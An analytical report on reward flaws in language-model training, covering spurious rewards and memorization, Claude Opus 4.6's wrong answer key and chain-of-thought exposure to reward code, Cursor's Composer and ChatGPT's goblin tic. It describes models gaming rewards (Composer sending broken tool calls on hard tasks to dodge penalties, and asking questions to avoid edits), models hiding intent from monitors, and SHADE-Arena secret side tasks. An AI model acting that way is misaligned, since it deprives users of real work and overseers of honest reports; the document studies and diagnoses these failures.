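Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as cited in the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent, against 3.8 percent for a Llama model. It also tested fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and on those only correct rewards gave steady gains. Shao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internal workings.

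Memorization may not fully explain the gains either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards can work without memorization if the model is already strong at the task. Chen and colleagues found gains in a stronger version of Llama but little gain in a smaller Qwen-Math model, and conclude that the model's strength matters more than contamination. But they describe the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated too, so their comparison does not rule out memorization. The review calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

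The starting score is at least as suspect as the mechanism. Liu and colleagues had found that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 percent on the same test with its standard prompt format and 69.0 percent with no format. Training with random rewards raised its score from 49.4 to about 70.8 percent. The two teams may have used different test settings, but most of the gain could have come from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the score to about 78.5 percent, so only the last eight points or so clearly required a meaningful reward.

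### Random reward as a control

Whatever the cause, the result gives researchers a control. If a new reward raises a model's score, they can repeat the training with rewards assigned by coin flip and see how much of the gain remains. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this, along with testing on several model families.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a random reward as a control. The paper's new reward raised the MATH-500 score by 4.65 points, while the random reward, with the same data, number of steps and optimizer, raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.65. This difference makes it much more likely that the content of the new reward produced the improvement.

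Running the random-reward control only once could easily lead a team to the wrong conclusion, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained saved copies of models on random rewards eight times each. From one copy, six runs improved and two got worse, while from an earlier copy of the same model, all eight got worse.

The random-reward control would also probably miss the length bias. When rewards are random, long and short answers are equally likely to have a positive or a negative advantage, so the pushes toward shorter and longer answers cancel on average. A flat length curve would therefore not show that the update rule is unbiased. Finding the bias requires keeping the real reward and changing only the update rule.

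## Claude Opus 4.6: a wrong answer key and a reward that read the model's reasoning, 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, was trained with mistakes in the reward itself, unlike GRPO's length bias, which distorted correct rewards. A wrong answer key apparently caused the model to contradict itself in capital letters about the area of a triangle. In a separate error that left almost no visible sign, some of the reward code had access to the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to hide from that code.

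### A triangle with two areas

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes excerpts from a training rollout on a geometry problem. The model reaches the equation −½S = −12, where S is the triangle's area, and correctly gets S = 24, but then states that the area is 48. It corrects the error, then writes 48 again. After several reversals, it writes "I think a demon has possessed me". Finally, it derives 24 once more but puts 48 in the final answer box.

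Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5. It discusses the behavior in a chapter on model welfare because the reasoning looked distressed. It did not see such distress in a pilot where people used the model for ordinary work.

Anthropic attributes the model's thrashing to a wrong answer key. The stored answer was 48, so training gave the model more reward for 48 than for the correct answer, 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect stored answers. Someone reading only the transcript would probably suspect a malfunction, since the model finds the right answer and seems unable to write it down.

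The strange behavior therefore earned reward. The written design was presumably to reward correct answers, so the wrong key counts as an implementation bug, but the mistake was in the data, and a programmer could have read all the grading code without finding it. Under the broad definition that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, writing 48 might count as gaming, much like submitting code that satisfies a faulty test. But the model doesn't seem to be after the score, since it spends most of the rollout trying to write 24.

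### How a wrong key can separate the answer from the working

Suppose the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

| What the model does | Reward if the key is 24 | Reward if the key is 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Computes 24, answers 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Computes 24, answers 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Miscalculates, answers 48 | 0 | 1 |

With the wrong key, training reinforces any rollout that happens to end in 48. The model could learn to produce 48 reliably by getting worse at arithmetic, but that would lower its reward on thousands of other problems. It could instead learn to associate the text of this one problem with 48, without losing reward on other problems. Training should favor the association and leave the model's arithmetic intact.

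The model then has two routes to an answer, which agree on most problems. On this problem, the working leads to 24 and the association leads to 48. A reward that checks only the final answer does little to train the model to make its working match that answer, so the conflict can persist. This explains the switching better than it explains the talk of demons, which earns no reward. The model may have been imitating how people write when they keep making the same mistake.

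### Evidence for the wrong-key explanation

Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with two tools. The first was an attribution graph, an approximate map of which internal features led to a given output. It traced the answer 48 to a feature that promotes saying "48" and was already active during the problem statement. The second was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. When Anthropic applied it to a token in the problem statement, its descriptions included "the standard answer is 48".

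Both results suggest that the model had memorized 48, but neither shows where it learned the number. If the problem and its wrong answer were also on the web, the model could have learned it in pretraining. Anthropic infers the link to the reward, writing that the wrong label "seems to have" set up the conflict. It reports no training run with a corrected key and doesn't explain how it determined the label was wrong. It also doesn't give a rate of thrashing on problems with correct labels, so it is hard to judge how much the association with wrong labels proves.

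The diagnosis is still probably right, and two easy tests could strengthen it. Anthropic could give the problem to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning and check whether it already writes 48 by mistake. It could also suppress the "say 48" feature. If the memorized answer is the cause, the model should then write 24 without switching to 48.

The model's apparent emotions are less help in finding the cause. Anthropic found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. A frustration feature was active when the model got stuck on an integral and every approach led back to I = I, which can happen without a wrong answer key. *Answer Thrashing*, a web summary of Anthropic's later findings, reports thrashing in about 0.01 percent of transcripts. It also reports that, on average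 across 40 examples, signs of emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first gave the wrong answer and subsided when it recovered. That pattern fits a conflict between two answers, whatever its cause.

### Reward code that could see the reasoning

Opus 4.6 can reason in writing before it replies, in text called the chain of thought (CoT) or scratchpad. Anthropic designed the reward to exclude this text. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

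This rule exists because a model penalized for what it writes in its scratchpad may learn to write something else and keep behaving as before. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehavior and made models hide their intent.

The Opus 4.6 system card discloses that a technical error broke the rule by letting the reward take the scratchpad into account in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes, mostly late in training. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

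In its April 2026 risk update for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of that model's training episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentages for them.

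Anthropic doesn't say how long the error went unnoticed, but it lasted through the training of at least three models. The February system card for Opus 4.6 mentions only the small breach, so Anthropic had probably not found the large one by then. According to comments on a forum copy of a post about the errors, the problem also affected Opus 4.7, in 7.8 percent of episodes, and Opus 4.8 to a much lesser extent.

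Both breaches are implementation bugs, because the code did what the design ruled out. The earlier exposure of Claude Opus 4's reasoning is harder to classify. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, Anthropic seems to have been unclear at the time about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure.

Anthropic monitors its models during training. In a test on realistic examples of reward hacking, a key part of this monitoring caught about 90 percent of them. But the monitoring checks episodes for bad behavior, and a scratchpad can look the same whether or not it is exposed to the reward.

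### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research's post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes a test that doesn't depend on the model behaving oddly. An investigator takes a random sample of recorded rollouts, changes only the reasoning in each, and runs the reward code again.

Write R(x, z, y) for the reward, where x is the task, z the reasoning, and y everything else the model did, including its answer. The design requires that

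R(x, z, y) = R(x, z′, y)

for any replacement reasoning z′. If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, a single difference proves that the reasoning affects the reward. When a language model does the grading, scores can vary from one run to the next, so the investigator has to score each version several times. Suppose a judge gives the original an average of 7 out of 10, with individual scores usually within half a point of that. If the average drops to 5 after the investigator adds "I'll make up the last figure" to the reasoning, random variation is a poor explanation.

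The replacement text should include admissions of the kinds of misbehavior a judge might penalize. A judge might give the same score to reasoning written in different styles but a lower score to any reasoning that admits cheating. Paraphrasing the reasoning would then leave the score unchanged, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no effect on the score.

This test could also settle a dispute in the comments on the post. One commenter argued that the exposure was harmless because the reward in office or computer tasks depends on whether the model finished the job, not on its reasoning. Others replied that a reward model may also grade conduct, and would naturally penalize a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account supports the second view. In some cases preference models, which score how good a response is, received the exposed reasoning, and Anthropic accepts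 that this would have supervised the reasoning to some extent.

The test would not have caught the wrong answer key. A grader that compares the final answer with 48 ignores the reasoning, as it should, but still rewards the wrong answer. Finding that error requires checking the key against an independent solution.

Redwood Research also suggests looking at what the reward code receives. It estimates that auditing 100 random samples would likely have caught the 8 percent error. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98 percent. Making sure the auditor recognizes the problem is harder, and Redwood's estimate assumes that someone has clearly told the auditor that the reasoning shouldn't be there.

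The same audit would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of finding the smaller error, and a 50 percent chance would have required nearly 7,000 samples. Redwood suggests focusing some of the auditing on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. Since both errors were confined to particular kinds of task, taking a few samples from every environment might work better than sampling at random from the whole run.

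Redwood thinks it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would catch such errors fairly reliably before training. Redwood guesses that many groups inside Anthropic were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake, but it calls this explanation wild speculation.

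### Reasoning as evidence of motive

When a model does something strange, investigators often read its reasoning first. A model that writes "the tests only check the first case, so I'll hard-code it" is probably gaming the tests. If the reasoning shows an honest misreading of the task, gaming is less likely. But the lack of an admission is evidence against gaming only if a model that was gaming would usually have admitted it.

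Let p be the investigator's initial probability that the model was knowingly gaming, and s the chance that a gaming model would leave this out of its reasoning. Assume that an innocent model never confesses. After finding no admission, the probability of gaming is

p·s / (p·s + 1 − p)

The SHADE-Arena test gives some idea of how much s can change. In it, a model is told to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26 percent. If those rates applied to gaming and the odds started even, silence would reduce the probability of gaming to about 21 percent for Opus 4.5 but only to about 43 percent for Opus 4.6. The figures for spontaneous gaming could be very different, because models in SHADE-Arena are told to be secretive.

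Penalizing admissions should make them rarer without making the remaining ones less believable. Other reasons a model gives for its behavior need more caution. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while acting in ways consistent with knowing it wasn't.

To test whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its scratchpad, Anthropic also fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts with their original reasoning and another on paraphrased versions. The two copies performed about equally well on AIME, so the exact wording probably didn't contain much hidden information. But if the original reasoning omits a motive, the paraphrase will too, so this result gives little reason to treat the absence of a stated motive as evidence that the model had none.

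It isn't clear that the exposure errors caused the drop in admissions. Anthropic points to two other possible causes. Opus 4.6 learned partly from earlier models' reasoning, and it sometimes writes text resembling its private reasoning in replies to users, where training can affect it. The Redwood Research post also expresses doubt that the errors are the main reason Anthropic's models reason less openly than OpenAI's. It suggests that the pressure on the models' replies probably carries over to their reasoning because they don't sharply separate thinking from replying.

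The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 gives this doubt some support. According to the forum comments, the large reduction in exposure had no significant effect on how often the model completed SHADE-Arena's side tasks undetected. But Opus 4.8 was less able to control the content of its reasoning than other recent Anthropic models, as one might expect if models had been learning that skill through exposure.

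Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a similar mistake at OpenAI, which OpenAI investigated more directly. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in their scores. A general measure of how well the reasoning reveals the model's behavior also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that measure unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

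Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence that the exposure did little harm, but noted that a rare effect might not show up in an average. For example, a model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader might lower its score only in those. The comparison of graders could not have ruled out disagreements even ten times as common, yet over a long enough training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3 percent chance that the training had suppressed something concerning of this sort.

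## Cursor's Composer and the broken tool calls, 2026

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a case in which training had taught its coding agent to send malformed commands, which an engineer would normally put down to a malfunction. The case appears in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues about how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live users. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions, in a cycle that takes about five hours.

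Composer calls tools by sending short structured requests to read a file or run a terminal command. If a request breaks the required format, the tool can't run it. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained a broken call. According to the post, Composer learned to send a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

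### What a broken call is worth

To illustrate the incentive with invented values, suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded rollout counts as 0. If the model's chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better by making a broken call and having the rollout discarded.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
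|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Once a broken call counts as a failure, an honest attempt has an expected reward 2p higher than a broken call, where p is the model's chance of success, so the attempt is better whenever p is above zero.

The filter would also have made the training data look better. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of success on each of 50 easy tasks and a 20 percent chance on each of 50 hard ones. If it tries them all, it succeeds on about 55. If it breaks its call on every hard task, it succeeds on only about 45, but the filter removes the hard tasks, so its success rate in the remaining data is about 90 percent instead of 55. Anyone checking whether the model benefits from broken calls would find no reward recorded for them, and would have to realize that a missing reward can be better than a negative one.

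### Learning from rollouts that training never uses

A discarded rollout produces no update, so it is not obvious how the model could learn to produce more discarded rollouts. Cursor doesn't explain this, so the explanation below is a reconstruction based on how such update rules generally work.

When an honest attempt fails, training lowers its probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so something else must become more likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed that penalizing a token the model has just produced raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to how likely each already was.

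Suppose that on some hard task Composer tries one fix 70 percent of the time and another 28 percent, and sends a broken call the other 2 percent. When either fix fails, it loses probability, most of which goes to the other fix and a little to the broken call. The broken call gains a little with each failure, and nothing on the hard task offsets those gains. On easy tasks the honest attempts usually succeed, which makes them more likely and the broken call less likely. The model can therefore learn to send broken calls on hard tasks without planning to, as long as it has some sensitivity to signs of difficulty and occasionally sends a broken call to begin with.

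The habit could also spread beyond the hardest tasks. Many update rules subtract an average reward, so discarding a rollout has the same effect as giving it exactly the average. Suppose there are equal numbers of tasks with success chances of 90, 60 and 30 percent, and the rule subtracts the average over all the rollouts it keeps. The average success rate is 60 percent, so on the hardest tasks a broken call does better than a typical attempt. Once those tasks have dropped out of the data, the average rises to 75 percent, and a broken call does better on the middle tasks too.

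GRPO would largely prevent this spread, because it compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such comparisons in simulated training. But a live user normally sees only one attempt at a request, so the real-time version probably needs a different average. Cursor hasn't said which one it uses.

### The same filter on answers that run too long

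Cursor gives no figures for the broken calls, but other teams have measured a similar filter, which discards answers that hit the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO, gives a good reason for discarding them, which is that a penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long.

The clearest experiment is in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and compared three ways of handling answers that the limit cut off. When the team counted these answers as wrong, fewer answers ran over and overall accuracy rose. When it removed them, the share of cut-off answers climbed steadily and overall accuracy fell, although accuracy on the remaining answers rose. The team says this "appears to be a form of reward hacking".

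The reason is a simple product:

overall accuracy = (share of answers that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish)

Filtering out unfinished answers leaves only the second factor for training to improve. The third method counted cut-off answers as zeros in the group average but didn't update on them, and its results fell in between. That makes sense because the zeros lower the average, which makes finished answers look better by comparison, so training still favors finishing.

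Others have had the same problem. Du, Liu and colleagues found in *UloRL* (2025) that outputs lengthened rapidly when they filtered out over-long answers, so they went back to counting those answers as wrong. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), over-long rollouts often came from agents stuck in a loop. Discarding those rollouts removed the examples that would have taught the agent not to loop, so looping could become more frequent.

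These results make Cursor's account more plausible, but they don't show that such filters are always harmful. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested a filter of this kind at four successive length limits. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30 percent of answers initially exceeded the limit, the filter helped. At 32,000, it lowered scores on two AIME competitions by 1.2 points each. When the limit is tight, many of the cut-off answers might have been right if allowed to finish. That reason for filtering is weaker for a broken tool call, which has already failed to do what the model needed.

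But a failed call isn't always the model's fault. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in synthetic environments, gives −1 for a badly formed call and 0 for an error in the environment. This is fairer than penalizing every failed call, but it relies on the agent being unable to cause environment errors at will. If the agent could cause them, and ordinary failures scored below 0, it would again have an incentive to trigger errors to avoid the penalty.

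### Questions in place of edits

Cursor's second example is subtler because the behavior looked desirable: Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. It received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses", and that the editing rate would have fallen sharply without intervention. They caught the decline by monitoring that rate and changed the reward to stabilize it.

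As far as the post says, the questions did not make training discard anything. The problem was in the reward itself, so this is a more ordinary case of a misspecified objective, assuming the code did what Cursor designed. The problem would also have been harder to spot from individual rollouts, because any one question might have been reasonable, whereas a broken call is clearly wrong. Only the falling edit rate showed that the model was asking too many questions.

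Cursor had used almost the same incentive on purpose in an earlier product. Tab, its autocomplete model, suggests a programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. A suggestion with a chance p of acceptance is then worth 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make no suggestion when p is below 25 percent. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users presumably accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

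For Tab, making no suggestion is a good outcome when the model can't predict what the programmer wants. A Composer user has asked for work, so doing nothing, though safe, is usually a failure. The reward arithmetic is the same in both cases, and a zero is sensible for Tab but a mistake for Composer only because the intended goals differ.

Under Tab's rule, making a suggestion gets more reward than staying silent once the suggestion is likely enough to succeed, so the suggestion rate should level off. If Composer's incentive never reversed, its reward may have lacked such a threshold, but Cursor doesn't say what the quirk was.

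### Endings with an accidental value

Robotics researchers had encountered a similar problem to the broken tool calls years earlier. Kostrikov and colleagues found that their imitation-learning agents could earn more by looping than by finishing the task when rewards were always positive. When rewards were always negative, agents could do better by ending the task early, because every step after the end implicitly counted as zero. For example, with 20 steps left at −0.5 each, an agent would receive −10 for finishing the task and 0 for quitting immediately.

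A third form of the reward could be positive or negative, but it tended to be negative early in training, when the network that compares the agent with the expert could easily tell them apart. Agents commonly learned to end the episode early rather than imitate the expert. Cursor describes very similar behavior, in which the model used broken tool calls to avoid negative reward.

An agent can learn from the bias alone. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the comparison network with an untrained one that gave the same output for every input. Every step earned the same positive reward, which contained no information about the expert. A simulated one-legged hopper trained on this reward still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright. An investigator who saw only the score might have concluded that the agent was learning from demonstrations.

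They fixed this by adding a marker for the state after an episode ends and letting the comparison network learn that state's reward from how the expert's episodes finished, instead of assuming it was zero. On two simulated robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, an agent with the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while the corrected algorithm learned quickly. Cursor's fix is cruder because it simply assigns broken calls a bad outcome, but it also replaces a value that had been set by accident.

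### Whether the filter was a bug

The post says that Cursor "discarded" the invalid examples and later fixed this by "correctly" including them. "Discarded" suggests that someone wrote the filter intentionally, and "correctly" suggests that Cursor now considers it a mistake. If the written design included discarding these examples, the code worked as intended and there was no implementation bug. If the design was to learn from every rollout and a programmer added the filter to stop malformed data from crashing the training job, the same line of code would be a bug. The post doesn't settle which happened, but it seems more likely that the filter was part of the design, since so many other teams have chosen one.

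Either way, the score for each completed rollout could have been sensible. The error was in which scores reached the update rule. A review of the reward code alone would probably have missed it, and so would hand-picked test cases unless someone traced a broken call through to the update.

Cursor presents the episode as reward hacking and argues that such hacks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated benchmark, because users who want to get work done will object. That argument works better for the clarifying questions than for the broken calls. A user may well have been annoyed by a broken call, but the filter discarded the example that would have let that annoyance affect training.

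### The comparison that would settle it

The evidence for the first example is thin. Cursor publishes no rate of broken calls before or after the fix, and no results from a training run that differs only in the filter. The claim that Composer broke its calls "deliberately" is the post's wording. If the filter worked as described, the incentive was real, but that doesn't prove the model responded to it.

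Hard tasks could produce more broken calls for ordinary reasons, such as needing longer and more complicated tool requests. Training can also go wrong without any such filter. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a team training a small research agent returned an error message after each malformed call and let the agent continue. After about 40 training steps, the agent began producing large numbers of malformed calls, which crashed the training. This looks more like instability than avoidance of difficult tasks. The team then ended any rollout with a malformed call and treated it as a format violation.

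Cursor could separate these explanations by training two copies of the same model, one with the filter and one that counts broken calls as failures. It would then measure how each copy's rate of broken calls varies with task difficulty. Difficulty would be judged by the starting model's success rate on each task, so that behavior learned in training can't affect it.

| Explanation | Broken calls with the filter | Broken calls when they count as failures |
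|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks cause more mistakes | Higher on hard tasks from the start, with little growth | Fall |
| Training is unstable | Grow on easy and hard tasks alike | May grow too |
| The model has learned to avoid penalties | Grow mainly on tasks it would probably fail | Fall |

An increase in broken calls mainly on hard tasks while the filter is on would be evidence of specification gaming. A drop after the fix would not be enough, because penalizing broken calls should also reduce honest mistakes. Even the increase on hard tasks would show only that the model's behavior depends on its chance of failure, not that it intends to escape a penalty.

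The fix may also be imprecise, because a penalty for a whole rollout applies to its good steps as well as the broken call. Cursor added targeted written feedback when training a later model, Composer 2.5, partly because a single reward for a very long rollout gives little indication of which tool call was bad.

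## ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–2026

In late 2025 ChatGPT began using goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, in answers unrelated to fantasy. No test score fell, no training metric spiked, and no code change was an obvious cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The reward seems to have worked as built, but it gave unusually high scores to creature metaphors.

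When a user chose a personality, ChatGPT placed instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow such prompts, and applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

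### Counting the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The post gives no starting rate, and OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming at the time.

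A raw count of "goblin" includes answers to people who asked about goblins. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend measuring both the share of answers that contain the word and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. The distinction mattered later in OpenAI's investigation, when OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

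Tests can miss a habit entirely if they use the wrong prompts. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described about an hour of tests on several GPT models. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten when asked for a creature starting with G. When asked for a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", it never chose "goblin", though the older GPT-5.2 did eight times out of ten. The author was inclined to doubt that training on human feedback was the cause, reasoning that a habit learned that way should have appeared in these tests.

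But the habit was to use goblins as metaphors, especially in playful conversation, and these prompts were requests for single words or topics to discuss. Ten samples are also too few to detect a rare habit. If one answer in a hundred contains a goblin, ten answers will contain none about 90 percent of the time. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the same post, came closer. He guessed that a few human raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had given their approval too much weight. OpenAI doesn't say whether human raters played any part.

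### Finding where they were concentrated

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. This time OpenAI divided the mentions by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

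(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration doesn't show that training caused the goblins. The prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than other users do. The calculation also counts an answer with five goblins five times.

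The change between models is better evidence. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news report on the post, gives figures from OpenAI's chart. Goblin mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881 percent from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, to about 40 times their earlier level. If the prompt and its users stayed roughly the same, they can't explain the rise.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither, and to check how the reward signals scored them. The Nerdy reward stood out because it consistently scored the outputs with those words higher.

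Comparing within a task matters because some tasks lead to more mentions of goblins and also happen to earn high scores. In the invented example below, the reward doesn't depend on whether the word "goblin" appears.

| Task | Outputs with "goblin" | Their average score | Outputs without it | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a fantasy quest | 50 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Explain a tax rule | 2 | 0.4 | 98 | 0.4 |
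| Both together | 52 | 0.78 | 148 | 0.54 |

Pooling the tasks makes the reward look strongly biased toward goblins, while comparing within each task correctly shows no difference.

In OpenAI's audit, the creature outputs scored higher on the Nerdy reward in 76.2 percent of datasets. This figure counts datasets rather than individual comparisons, so a slight difference in a dataset counts the same as a large one. The post gives neither the size of the differences nor the number of datasets. A reward unrelated to creature mentions would score these outputs higher in about half of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with the creature outputs scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 1.3 percent of the time. Checking many reward signals makes it more likely that one will stand out by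 chance, but OpenAI already had a reason to suspect this one.

Even when two answers address the same task, the one with a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favored the playfulness. Testing the effect of the word itself requires changing only the word. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) uses a similar test for another verbal tic, comparing reward model scores for sentences with and without a clause beginning "rather than". All four reward models tested gave higher scores to the sentences with the clause. A control comparison suggested that length and tone were not the whole reason, although in one set of sentences only two of the models scored the clause clearly higher than the control.

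*RewardExplainer* (2026) makes the check stricter by requiring the score to change as predicted both when a feature is added and when it is removed. OpenAI could take an answer that calls a memory leak "a goblin eating your RAM", replace the goblin with an otter and then with a slow drip, and score all three versions. That would show whether the reward was higher for goblins, for creatures in general or for any vivid metaphor.

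The answer would affect how to fix the habit, but training could have produced it in any of these cases. An update rule such as GRPO credits every token in an answer equally, so it can make "goblin" more likely even when the reward came entirely from the jokes around it. A reward for playfulness in general would also help explain why OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the overused words.

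### How the habit left its own condition

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also became more common without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion.

That is roughly what one would expect if training had made the word more likely under every prompt, since the same weights produce all the model's answers. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and adding δ to one token's score multiplies its odds by e^δ. Suppose training adds 1.39 to the score for "goblin" under all prompts, which multiplies its odds by four. A 2 percent chance of the word under the Nerdy prompt would become about 7.5 percent, and a 0.05 percent chance without that prompt would become about 0.2 percent. If the model had instead learned to use the word more only under the Nerdy prompt, the chance without it would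 have stayed at 0.05 percent.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of spread in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small model to respond to multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers under either name. The model came to take the Alice role almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

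The name "Alice" spread because it came with the behavior that earned the reward, and "goblin" may have spread with a playful style in the same way. But Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters into their model beforehand, so their experiment shows that a word can spread this way but leaves open whether "goblin" did in ChatGPT.

The parallel rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because another reward or a new batch of training text could have raised both rates together. And the changes between released models varied widely by personality. According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions rose by 737 percent under Quirky and 265 percent under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. The two sets of figures may be compatible, since released models go through several stages of training and a prompt asking for a businesslike tone might suppress goblins in any model. OpenAI doesn't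 discuss the difference. The figures for released models suggest that the habit spread mostly to styles that resembled Nerdy.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had it

The habit could also spread through text. Developers often reuse a model's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. If the examples contain "goblin", the model learns to write it even without a reward for it, and the habit can pass to later generations of models. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but doesn't give the number or say what share came from Nerdy conversations.

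OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is weak evidence about what had happened in training, because replacing the Nerdy responses with ones that mentioned goblins at the average rate for other responses would have cut total mentions by about 66 percent without any change to the model. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

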